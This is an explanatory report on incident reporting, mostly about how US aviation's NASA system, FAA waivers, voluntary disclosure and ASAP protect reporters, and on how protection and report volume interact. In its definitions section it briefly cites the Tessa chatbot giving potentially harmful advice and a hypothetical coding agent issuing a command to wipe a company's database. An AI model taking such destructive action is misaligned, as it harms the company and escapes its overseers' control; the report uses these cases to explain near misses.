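# Protecting reporters and managing the volume of reports in AI incident reporting

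## What is incident reporting for, and why do protection and volume affect each other?

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of failures and near misses so that other people can avoid future failures. Airlines, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants all run reporting systems, and volunteers and legislators have begun to build them for artificial intelligence. These systems need people who are willing to describe events that may get them punished, and other people who have time to read the reports and act on them.

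The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which other fields usually take as their model, came out of an air crash. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The controller cleared it for approach 44 miles out without giving a minimum altitude, and the crew took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet. The captain noticed that their chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the way to the next navigation point, but decided that it did not apply to his flight. The aircraft hit the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

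Another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier, but had landed safely. *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what happened next. The crew realised how low they had been only when they went over the chart after landing. They told their employer, which had started a programme that January to let pilots report anonymously and without punishment. The airline contacted the Dulles control tower and believed afterwards that controllers would handle the approach differently in future. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, found that they all read it correctly, and decided that it had nothing to recommend to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It did send its own crews a notice warning that the words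 "cleared for approach" generally meant they were on their own. But no system existed for passing such details to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

Several organizations knew about the problem before the crash. The airline had told the tower, and both the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. The NTSB found that the crash was caused partly by the FAA's failure to act on a problem it had known about for several years. Witnesses also testified that pilots and controllers had kept reports of unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment.

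### The basic terms

An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it, although laws on AI often use narrower definitions. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, give the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down after it reportedly gave advice that could hurt people seeking help. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) might issue a command to wipe a company's database, and an engineer might cancel it in time. A hazard is a condition that makes an incident possible, such as the agent's permission to delete data without asking anyone.

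Mandatory reporting is required by law. For example, California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Voluntary reporting is reporting that nobody has to do, such as sending a news story about a faulty chatbot to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to edit.

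Reports also differ in who knows the sender. In an open report, the sender's name is public. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard, so a submission credited there is open. If the engineer who stopped the coding agent wants to warn other companies, she could write to an independent body that knows her name but does not disclose it, which would make her report confidential. If she instead uses a web form that records nothing about her, her report is anonymous, and nobody can ask her what permissions the agent had.

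The difference between confidential and anonymous reporting matters in practice because analysts cannot go back to an anonymous reporter for more detail, and they have less reason to trust what they read. Barach and Small, two anaesthetists, studied reporting outside medicine in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000). Of the twelve systems they listed in detail, ten were confidential and only two were anonymous. They still saw a case for anonymity when a system is new and people do not yet trust it.

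### Seven choices in designing a system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides, and sorts the design choices into seven dimensions. The table lists the options in each dimension alongside the programme that received the October 1974 report.

| Dimension | Options | The airline's programme in 1974 |
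|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Pilots, to their own airline |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations (hazards exposed to the outside world), near misses, harm events | Any incident or suggestion that bore on safety |
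| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymous if the pilot wished |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | A notice to the airline's own crews, and contact with the tower |

Most of these settings worked, since the crew reported and the airline looked into it. But the airline was the only regular receiver, and there was no channel for passing the lesson on to pilots at other airlines.

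### Learning and accountability

The first row of the table constrains most of the others. A system built for learning needs detailed reports of many small events, including the embarrassing parts, to explain why they happened. It has little need to identify who was at fault. A system built for accountability has to establish who was responsible for a serious harm, and it needs a named party, a legal duty to report and a receiver with the power to impose penalties.

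Each of those features discourages the people whose reports the learning system needs. Wei and Heim argue that a voluntary channel straight to a regulator will attract few reports from people the regulator can fine. They found few systems that pursue both goals, and they suggest building separate ones. But fear of exposure can still affect a separate system. In hospital research they cite, it affected a hospital's internal system because the law required staff to pass some reports, with names, to the government.

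Accountability is no less important a goal. Wei and Heim review a study of US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The study found that the laws cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent, possibly because firms that had to report became more careful. It also found that where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key too. Companies have good reason to read a mandate's wording closely, so the mandate may bring in only the reports that the wording requires.

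### What a reporter risks

Barach and Small tabulated what stops people and organisations from reporting. Sorted by who does the punishing, the main risks are these:

- A penalty from a regulator, such as a fine, or the suspension of a professional licence and the loss of the income that depends on it.
- Dismissal, or quieter reprisals from managers and colleagues.
- A civil suit. Doctors fear malpractice claims and higher insurance premiums, and companies fear litigation and its costs.
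- Prosecution. The limited immunity that aviation offers its reporters covers only non-criminal offences.
- Bad publicity, which can cost a person their reputation and a company its customers.

Protecting people from one consequence of reporting does not protect them from the others. A regulator can waive its own fine, but it cannot stop an employer from sacking the person who reported or a newspaper from printing the story. Wei and Heim cite research in which people still feared being identified even in anonymous systems. In the same research, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. That figure measures stated intentions, so actual reporting under such protection could differ.

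Organisations also have a worry that individuals mostly do not, because a company with a hazard on file can no longer claim ignorance of it. The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* mentions the concern that courts may award punitive damages against an organisation that received a report, did nothing, and then had the accident. Some firms respond by writing less down, according to work on cybersecurity that Wei and Heim cite.

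### How far near misses outnumber harm

Near misses appeal to safety researchers because there are so many of them, though their frequency is less certain than the literature tends to suggest. Barach and Small say they are 3 to 300 times as common as adverse events (injuries caused by medical care). The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) gives a range of 7 to 100 times. Both took their ranges from earlier work.

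One hospital study probably supplied both ends of the Institute's range. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) covered 379 consecutive admissions to three medical units over 51 days, using charts, medication sheets and staff reports. The researchers found 530 medication errors in 10,070 orders. Five of those errors injured a patient. The researchers also found 35 "potential" adverse drug events, which could have injured someone but did not. For every injury caused by an error, there were therefore 7 potential injuries and 106 errors of all kinds.

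That is a fifteenfold difference within a single set of wards, due entirely to what one counts as a near miss. More than half of the 530 errors involved a missing dose. The ratio depends just as much on which injuries are counted. The team found 25 drug injuries in all, most of which it did not link to any error, and comparing the 35 potential injuries with those 25 gives a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. This is close to what another group of hospital investigators told The Hospitalist, that near misses were "at least as common as adverse events and perhaps more frequent". All of these numbers rest on a handful of actual injuries, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any of them.

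The figure of 300 also appears in older work outside medicine. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of industrial safety, proposed that there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for each major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that this was only an estimate, though people often call it a law. Frank Bird later analysed more than 1.5 million reported incidents and found 600 harmless ones for each serious injury. These ratios also depend on who is willing to report. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives figures for US railroads from 1997 to 2000, when the railroads' own workers had 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, or 284 injuries for each death. Contractors had 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or about 47 for each death (the chapter prints 77, but its own counts do not give that). Contractors may do more dangerous work, or they may leave more of their injuries unreported.

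In the reports that people actually file, incidents that reached the patient can even outnumber near misses. They made up 73 per cent of the reports in *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, while near misses made up only 26 per cent. A survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, suggests how often near misses go unreported. Some 70 per cent of the nurses had seen at least one in the past year, but fewer than a third of those nurses had formally reported any. Fear is only part of the reason. A nurse in *Fix and forget or fix and report* described picking up the wrong bag of fluid, noticing, and putting it back. Officially that called for a report, but the nurse said "we would drown in paperwork if we did that".

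The value of those missing reports depends on whether near misses have the same causes as real harm. The Institute of Medicine called this an assumption that nobody had firmly established in health care. The best evidence it had came from railways, where research by Wright found that near misses and damaging train accidents had broadly the same pattern of causes. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* uses Wright's work to argue nearly the opposite. In confidential reports from Scottish railways, technical faults made up 21 per cent of the causes of near misses but 1 per cent of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver skipping a step in a brake test. Remote managerial causes made up 30 per cent for near misses and 54 per cent for unsafe acts.

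The two readings are compatible because they compare different things. Near misses resembled accidents, while broken rules differed from both. If that holds elsewhere, a system that lowers its reporting threshold (the test for which events people should report) from near misses to every departure from procedure will collect a different kind of information, as well as more of it.

### The loop

Protecting reporters and managing the volume of reports affect each other through the people who report. They are usually separate topics, the first for lawyers and the second for database operators.

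Suppose that a team of analysts can read 1,000 reports a month and receives 1,000. The regulator then promises not to punish reporters, and 2,000 arrive. The promise has worked, and such an increase is plausible because people see many near misses that they never report. But reading reports takes skilled staff time. One estimate in *Motivations for Incident Reporting* is that the aviation system was spending about $100 on each report when it received 30,000 a year. Unless the team grows or gets better at choosing what to read, half of the reports will go unread. An unread report changes nothing, and its sender, who took a risk and took the time to write it, hears nothing back. That person may not report again, so the number of reports can fall even though the legal protection is as strong as before.

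The evidence for that last step is mostly expert judgement, with some evidence from behaviour. The Institute of Medicine expected people's willingness to keep reporting to depend greatly on whether they saw effects in their own workplace. Barach and Small, who interviewed directors of reporting systems, listed quick, meaningful feedback as a condition for success, alongside immunity and confidentiality. Wei and Heim note that some US railroads left a confidential scheme for reporting close calls because they thought it ineffective.

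Staff who see their reports lead to improvements can also come to trust the system and report more. The Institute of Medicine described this as a slower benefit of near-miss systems, and some hospital managers valued it above the analysis itself. It also increases the number of reports that have to be read.

A higher threshold for reporting would reduce volume, and Wei and Heim advise against thresholds so low that a system fills up with reports of doubtful use. But a high threshold mainly excludes near misses and hazards. A system that accepted only accidents would have excluded the October 1974 flight, which harmed nobody. A narrow definition can also miss a danger that nobody has yet thought to define. Barach and Small cite research in which broad, even ambiguous definitions helped organisations to find such dangers.

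AI changes the balance between protecting reporters and managing volume because some of the reporters are machines. AI companies already run software that flags suspicious exchanges between users and models, and this software can't be fired or discouraged. The analysts who check its alerts still get discouraged, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that their workload may grow as AI systems and their monitors scale. Human reporters are also still needed, since they reported 38 per cent of the incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite.

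## How does aviation protect a person who reports a mistake?

In the United States, a pilot who accidentally breaks a flying rule can report it to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which grew out of the 1974 crash near Dulles. The regulator, the FAA, promises not to use the report against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it also promises to waive the penalty, on four conditions.

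The system separates two jobs that a regulator would normally combine. NASA receives and analyses the reports, while the FAA grants the legal protection and pays for most of the work. NASA pays for the system's director, which NASA (2017) describes as a way to ensure independence. The FAA first tried to collect reports itself and got none in six months, according to Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, in *Safety through confidentiality* from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. *ASRS*, NASA's paper on the system's first 25 years, explains that NASA had no power to fine or ground anybody and wanted the reports for its own research on human error.

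The people who read the reports are mostly retired controllers and mechanics, and working or retired pilots. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a private pilot misreads her chart and flies for two minutes through controlled airspace near a large airport without the permission she needs. No other aircraft comes close, but the airport's radar records her track. She realises her mistake at home that evening and fills in NASA's form.

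The identification strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details, and the account of the event goes below it. NASA stamps the report with the date it arrived, and its staff first check whether it describes a crime or an accident, which the system does not protect. They refer reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. Both kinds are sent with the reporter's name still on them. NASA asks people not to submit such reports, and gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of crimes.

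Her report describes neither. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how much more work it needs, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If the chart were misleading, they could warn the FAA immediately, leaving out anything that could identify her. They may also call her to ask which chart she was using and where she thought the boundary was.

NASA then sends the strip back to her and keeps no copy. The analysts delete whatever else could identify her or anyone she mentioned, a step called de-identification. They replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". If several people reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. When a report has gone through full analysis and its record has entered the public database, NASA destroys the original.

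Her report is therefore confidential while the analysts are working on it and anonymous afterwards, when NASA no longer holds anything that could identify her. This also means that nobody can ask her new questions if a similar report comes in a year later.

Because NASA returns the strip, the pilot has to keep her own proof of filing. If the FAA takes action against her, she must show the stamped strip to prove that she filed on time, and she cannot get a duplicate from NASA if she has thrown it away. Each pilot must also file separately, because only the person named on the strip is eligible for the waiver. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) relayed a warning about this from ASRS officials, who had been getting reports written "on behalf of myself and the first officer".

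The procedure seems to have kept reporters' names confidential. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular that sets out the terms, states that the system's confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. Connell made the same claim in 2018, when the total had passed a million reports. Both sources have a stake in the programme, but a pilot whose name had leaked would have had good reason to complain publicly.

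### The report and the penalty

The first protection is a use restriction, a rule that an authority may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. It has the force of law under section 91.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions are accidents and criminal offences. The agency's enforcement manual, FAA (2022), specifies that the restriction covers the strip as well as the account, which matters because a pilot must produce the strip to claim the waiver.

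But the rule protects only the report, so the FAA can still use other evidence of the event. Air traffic control facilities have to tell the FAA promptly about any incident that may involve a violation, and Air Facts Journal points out that the FAA usually has its own information by the time it investigates. In our pilot's case, it has the radar recording of her flight and can build its whole case from that without seeing what she wrote.

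The second protection, the waiver of sanction, deals with that situation. The FAA may still find that she broke the rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate (her licence to fly) if all four of the circular's conditions hold:

1. The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
2. It did not involve a criminal offence or an accident, or an action under section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code that discloses a lack of qualification or competency. (The FAA uses that section to re-examine pilots and to take away their certificates.)
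3. In the 5 years before the event, no FAA enforcement action had found that she violated the aviation statutes or any regulation made under them.
4. She proves that she delivered or posted a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of the date when she became aware of it or should have done.

The third condition covers any violation, though one appeals court has paraphrased this as a "similar" violation. The circular also leaves out air traffic controllers who have a separate reporting programme, and the manual leaves out passengers.

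Even when the FAA waives a penalty, it issues an order that sets out the facts, the rules the pilot broke and the sanction being waived. Under the third condition, that finding of a violation makes the pilot ineligible for another waiver for the next five years, though she can still file reports. Some pilots care enough about the finding to contest it. In *FAA v. Merrell*, an airline pilot had climbed on an instruction meant for another aircraft. The FAA agreed at the outset that he had filed his report on time, but the two sides still litigated the violation as far as the US Court of Appeals.

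The waiver also has a weaker legal basis than the use restriction. It appears in an advisory circular, which states that its contents do not have the force of law. However, a federal court has held the FAA to the waiver at least once, in a 2016 case described below.

### Changing the facts

The table shows the same flight with one fact changed at a time, assuming the FAA pursues a formal penalty. The FAA may well choose a milder option, such as a warning or extra training, for a two-minute mistake.

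| What happened | Can the FAA use her report against her? | Does it waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| She misread the chart and filed on day 4 | No | Yes, but the finding of violation stands |
| The same, but the radar missed her and nobody noticed | No | The FAA has no case, so there is no penalty to waive |
| She saw the boundary and cut the corner to save time | No | No, the violation was deliberate |
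| She knew about her mistake that evening but filed on day 15 | No | No, she missed the deadline |
| The FAA had found her in violation of another rule three years earlier | No | No, the 5 years have not passed |
| A second pilot shared the flying, and she filed one report for both | No | For her only |
| She collided with another aircraft and its pilot died | Yes, and NASA forwards it with her name on it | No, accidents fall outside the programme |

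The middle column hardly changes. She loses the waiver if she files late, had bad intent, or has a previous violation, but none of these conditions is in the regulation, so the FAA still cannot use what she wrote. She therefore has nothing to lose with the FAA by filing unless there has been an accident or a crime.

The last row is harsh. She made the same mistake as in the first row, but loses both protections because another aircraft was there. The exclusion is easier to justify by how much her report would add to what investigators learn than by fairness. Investigators will examine a fatal collision whatever she writes, but after a harmless mistake her report may be the only account of why it happened. NASA similarly describes the purpose of ASRS as filling the gaps that accident investigations leave.

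The start of the 10-day deadline can also be disputed. If she never noticed her mistake and first heard of it in a letter from the FAA on day 30, she could argue that her 10 days began with the letter. The FAA could reply that she should have known earlier, for instance because a controller had called her on the radio at the time.

### What counts as inadvertent

Most of the litigation is about the first condition. Pilots have lost the waiver under it even when everyone agreed they had not meant to break a rule.

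The leading case began on the night of 31 July 1979, when Western Airlines Flight 44, a Boeing 737, landed at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan. The captain, Lowell Ferguson, had more than 12,000 flying hours and a clean record. Neither he nor his first officer had flown into Sheridan before, but each believed the other had. They saw runway lights and headed for them. Ferguson realised the mistake only when the nose wheel sank into the ground beyond the runway.

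The FAA suspended Ferguson's certificate for 60 days, and he claimed the waiver. He argued that "inadvertent" means "not deliberate". He also pointed out that earlier versions of the circular expressly excluded reckless conduct, but the version in force when he landed did not. In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board*, Judge Alarcon (1982) rejected both arguments. The court read "inadvertent" and "not deliberate" as two separate tests, and held that an inadvertent act is one that does not result from "a purposeful choice".

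The court explained this with a cup of coffee. Someone who knocks the cup over while turning suddenly has acted inadvertently, but someone who balances it on the edge of a table has not, even if they never wanted it to spill, because they could have put it somewhere safer. Likewise, the waiver covers a pilot who flies at the wrong height after misreading the altimeter, but not one who chooses not to look at it. In the court's view, Ferguson had made three choices of this kind. He had not studied the chart properly, he had not used radio aids to identify the airport (one of them would have taken ten or fifteen seconds), and he had let the first officer land when company rules required him to do it himself.

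The ruling says that the waiver does not cover recklessness, and the court found that Ferguson had been reckless. It also contains a much broader idea, that the waiver does not cover an error that follows from a choice. This could exclude many mistakes, because most have some choice behind them if one looks back far enough.

The NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals against the FAA, has tended towards the broad idea. In *Hinson v. Fausak* (1994), a pilot had flown an instrument approach that required distance-measuring equipment, knowing that his Cessna had none. He believed this was legal as long as he cancelled his instrument flight plan before landing. The first judge accepted that he believed it and waived a 180-day suspension. The Board reinstated the suspension, ruling that the judge should have asked whether the pilot made a purposeful choice, not whether he intended to break the rules.

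The Board then had to explain why it had allowed a waiver two years earlier for a pilot named Halbert. His aircraft had become unairworthy in flight, and he had landed at the place he thought safest, although the rule required him to land at the first safe place. Halbert had plainly chosen where to land, but the Board said he had misunderstood the rule, whereas Fausak had tried to get around it. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what each pilot intended, which the Board had just told the judge not to consider.

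In the case closest to our pilot's, a man named Schwarzmann took off inside the restricted zone around Washington while his transponder (the device that identifies an aircraft to radar) was sending the wrong code. According to AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, he said he had asked the control tower to check it before he left, but the tower did not have the equipment. The Board did not think he had broken the rule deliberately, but it upheld a 30-day suspension because he had suspected a fault and flown anyway. Shackelford's *NTSB rejects ASRP waiver of sanction for D.C. ADIZ incursion*, a commentary on a law firm's website, calls this reasoning troubling because the result depends on whether the judge looks at the wrong code, which was an accident, or the takeoff, which was a choice.

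The FAA has apparently taken this argument further. AOPA's lawyer had heard of it denying waivers to pilots who strayed into temporarily restricted airspace after skipping the pre-flight briefing that would have warned them, on the theory that skipping the briefing was a deliberate choice. By that reasoning, our pilot would be protected if she misread the chart but might not be if she never looked at it.

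The pilot also has to prove that she acted inadvertently, and that can conflict with the rest of her defence. In a 2011 case, a pilot named Ricotta missed an assigned altitude of 11,000 feet and blamed his instruments. When that failed, he argued that he had misread them. The Board found that he had only his own word for this and could not explain how he had misread two independent altimeters. He lost his certificate for 45 days. One Board member, Robert Sumwalt, agreed with the result but found the case "troubling", because he thought the vast majority of altitude deviations by professional pilots are inadvertent. Shackelford suggests that Ricotta might have done better to admit to inattention from the start, but doubts that the Board would have accepted even that.

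One pilot has successfully challenged the broad reading in a federal appeals court. In September 2011, Richard Boeta flew a jet through high-altitude airspace where controllers keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. Operators need FAA authorisation to fly there. The company that held the authorisation for this jet had given it up four months earlier without telling him. Boeta filed his report within the 10-day limit, but the FAA suspended him for 60 days. The NTSB upheld the suspension because he "chose not to check" the authorisation.

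Judge Wiener (2016), writing for two of the three judges in *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, ordered the FAA to waive the penalty. The majority reasoned that no regulation required a pilot to re-check the operator's authorisation before every flight, and that the company had a duty to tell Boeta about changes. The NTSB had also once granted the waiver to a pilot who had not looked in the tanks before take-off and ran out of fuel four miles short of his destination, and the majority saw little sense in treating a paperwork mistake more strictly. The dissenting judge thought Boeta's violation was not inadvertent. Boeta knew that his flight papers no longer came from the company with the authorisation, so he had good reason to check and did not.

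*Boeta* did not overturn the coffee-cup test, and the two decisions are fairly consistent if a failure to check counts as a choice only when a rule required the check. Ferguson had ignored three such duties, while Boeta, in the majority's view, had ignored none. But the majority also wrote that the answer depends on the details of each case, so a pilot filling in the form can't be sure whether her failure to check will count as a choice.

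### Does the waiver reward carelessness?

If two pilots misread the same chart, the one who knows to file the NASA form can keep flying while the other loses her certificate for a month. The form does not make the first pilot more careful. Filing may show only that a pilot has had good advice, though the FAA says it shows "a constructive attitude" that will tend to prevent future violations. AOPA's lawyers recommend the form and openly give the waiver of the penalty as a reason to file.

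The conditions answer a good part of this objection. A pilot who is repeatedly careless gets the benefit once, because the first finding disqualifies her for five years. A reckless pilot does not get it at all, and after *Ferguson* neither does one who skipped a check that the rules required. The FAA can also still remove people who should not be flying. Its enforcement manual separates penalties that punish and deter, such as fines and fixed suspensions, from remedial ones, such as revoking a certificate. The waiver covers fines and fixed suspensions, and it does not apply to a case that reveals a lack of competence. A pilot also has only 10 days to decide whether to report, and she may not yet know whether anyone noticed the mistake.

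The waiver does forgive ordinary carelessness the first time, so that part of the objection is true. It would be useless otherwise, since most honest accounts of a mistake will include ordinary carelessness. One of the dictionaries that Wiener consulted defines inadvertence as "a result of carelessness". The FAA gives up a suspension of a month or two and gets an explanation of the error that its radar could not have supplied. Connell told AOPA that about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule, so many reporters do not need forgiving.

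The stricter the tribunals are about carelessness, though, the less a pilot can rely on the promise of a waiver. Wiener warned that pilots will be less likely to take part if they follow the procedure and don't get the protection, and Shackelford made the same complaint about the Schwarzmann decision. Neither offered any figures. The effect may be modest, because a pilot who doubts that she will get the waiver is still better off filing. The FAA can't use the report against her however a judge interprets "inadvertent", so she loses only the time it takes to write it. But this reasoning only applies to pilots who know that the two protections are separate, and a pilot who hears that a colleague filed a report and was suspended anyway may not distinguish between them.

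## What other kinds of protection exist, and what does each leave exposed?

NASA's reporting system protects a pilot from the FAA, but her employer can still dismiss her and an injured passenger can still sue. It also does little for an airline that has itself broken a rule. Regulators and legislators have created schemes for other reporters. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for aviation workers alone. The five schemes below protect airlines, airline staff, hospitals, European aviation workers and the victims of cyberattacks.

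### Airlines that report themselves

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program lets a company report its own violation and avoid a fine. Suppose an airline's maintenance planner finds on a Tuesday morning that four aircraft have flown past the date for a required check of their emergency slides. If the airline tells the FAA and the FAA accepts the report, it takes no action against the company. Advisory circular 00-58C, the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), sets five conditions for acceptance:

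1. The company notified the FAA immediately after detecting the apparent violation, within 24 hours at most, and before the FAA learned of it by other means.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. The violation does not show that the company is unqualified, or raise a reasonable question about it.
4. The company took immediate action, satisfactory to the FAA, to stop the conduct that caused the violation.
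5. The company has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" and a timetable that satisfy the FAA. The fix must include a later self-audit to check that it worked.

The airline therefore has until Wednesday morning to file, and it must ground the four aircraft until it has checked the slides. The fix might be a change to the planning software that let the dates slip. The FAA closes the case only when the airline has done everything it promised, including the audit.

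The 24 hours start when the airline detects the problem, so it can still qualify if the slides have been overdue for a year. But the FAA ordinarily rejects disclosures that a company makes during an investigation, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident or incident.

If the FAA rejects the report, it investigates the violation and may use everything in the report as evidence, unless it rejected the report because no violation occurred. This is much riskier for an airline than reporting to NASA's system is for a pilot. The airline must decide within a day, probably before it understands what went wrong, whether to give its regulator a document that could be used against it. Two of the five conditions depend on whether the FAA is satisfied, and the circular does not have the force of law. The airline can at least ask the next level of FAA management to settle a dispute over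 the fix.

The planner has less protection than the airline. The policy covers staff only if a deficiency in the company's procedures led directly to their violation, they did not act intentionally or recklessly, they told the company immediately, and the company immediately told the FAA about both the violation and the deficiency. Otherwise the inspector decides what to do about them. An airline that blames a careless planner instead of its own software may leave the planner without protection. The circular also doesn't stop the airline from firing the planner.

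### The Southwest inspections

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 older Boeing 737s. The aircraft had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections fell due. Southwest reported this through the voluntary disclosure programme, which already required a company to end a violation at once. But it kept flying the aircraft for about another week, on some 1,450 flights, while it caught up with the inspections. Mechanics found cracks in several of the aircraft.

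The FAA supervisor who oversaw the airline's maintenance knew that the aircraft were still flying and accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress and testified before a House committee in April 2008. The FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine in March, about a year after the disclosure, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

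Critics of company self-disclosure have a strong case here. The programme's written conditions were strict, but enforcing them depended on an official who worked closely with the airline. Because the FAA keeps disclosures confidential, passengers had no way to learn that the agency had waived a condition meant to protect them. They found out because two employees publicly challenged their supervisor.

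The case is a weaker argument for having no programme at all, because the failure was in the FAA's enforcement of its own conditions. The aircraft had been flying overdue for inspection for about nine months when Southwest reported them, and the FAA had not stopped them. Without the offer of a waiver, the airline would have had a reason to carry out the inspections without telling the FAA.

Congress responded in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012. Section 344 required inspectors to verify that airlines were fixing the underlying causes of the violations they disclosed, and to check that nobody had already found or disclosed a violation with the same causes. It also required a supervisor to review each disclosure after the inspector did. Another section barred former inspectors from representing an airline before the FAA for two years if they had recently overseen it. The current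 circular includes the check for repeated causes, and it requires a senior manager in the local FAA office to agree before an inspector accepts or closes a report.

These reforms added a second person to the decision, but that person works in the same office, and the reforms gave outsiders no way to see the disclosures. The FAA has also made the programme more lenient in one respect. Until 2015, it linked its database of disclosures to its enforcement database and responded even to accepted disclosures with an administrative action, a formal step short of a fine. It has since ended both practices. This should make airlines more willing to report, but it also leaves less on record against a company that repeatedly discloses violations.

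### Airline staff and the three-party committee

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) covers employees. An airline or repair company sets up a program by agreement with the FAA and, usually, a union. Staff send reports to a committee of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the terms.

A mechanic might realise after a shift that he fitted the wrong bolts to a cargo door, and report it. The committee reads his report, may interview him, and decides whether to accept it. It works by consensus, meaning each member can live with the decision, even if it is nobody's first choice. If the members can't agree about a report involving a violation, the FAA inspector decides. Since 2018, federal law has presumed that such a report qualifies unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it.

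Once the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the mechanic. He may have to retrain, and if he fails to complete the training, the committee can withdraw his protection. The training should not appear in his personnel file. If his report also shows that the airline broke a rule, the airline can still use the voluntary disclosure programme, even though the FAA has already learned of the violation from him.

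The committee must exclude several kinds of report, and what happens next depends on the reason:

- **Crime, drugs, alcohol and lies.** The FAA calls these the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The FAA may use the whole report as evidence and pass it to the police, and the employer may use it for discipline.
- **Reckless or intentional violations, and events outside the person's job.** The FAA inspector may tell colleagues the date, the flight and the apparent violation. They can then open their own investigation, but they may not use the rest of the report. The committee can make an exception for a pilot who broke a rule to deal with an emergency in flight.
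- **Repeated violations.** The committee may exclude a report if the same person has made the same mistake for the same reason before, and earlier corrective action did not prevent it. The FAA can then investigate on the same terms as for a reckless violation.

The middle category gives a weaker guarantee than NASA's system, where the FAA may not use even information derived from a report. The FAA cannot use an ASAP report of a deliberate shortcut as evidence, but it can use the report to find other evidence.

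Reporting can also put colleagues at risk. If the mechanic mentions that a second mechanic checked his work and missed the bolts, the committee may invite her to file her own report. If she gets the invitation but does not file in time, the inspector refers her case for investigation.

Unlike NASA's system and company self-disclosure, ASAP gives some protection from dismissal. The employer may not use an accepted report to start or support discipline, but it may use anything it learned independently. If another employee noticed the bolts first, the airline can discipline the mechanic on that evidence, so his job is safest when his report is the only way anyone could have found out. Conklin, a lawyer at Adams & Reese, quotes a 2015 opinion from the FAA's chief counsel confirming that employers may use independent evidence even when a report has been accepted. According to Conklin, employers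 typically do not discipline staff over accepted reports, because they want people to keep reporting, and a union can negotiate stronger terms.

The FAA's circular offers no protection in lawsuits by passengers, and federal courts have disagreed about whether such protection exists. A Florida court recognised a limited privilege for ASAP reports in 1997, in litigation over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. A Kentucky court refused to do so in 2008, after a crash at Lexington.

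### Hospital reports and the courts

American hospitals worry more about lawsuits than about regulators, so Congress gave them a different kind of protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created an evidentiary privilege, a legal bar on obtaining or using a document in court proceedings. It covers reports that hospitals prepare for and send to patient safety organisations, outside bodies that collect reports from many hospitals and look for common causes. Such a report becomes "patient safety work product", which patients cannot obtain in a malpractice suit and a state licensing board cannot use against a doctor.

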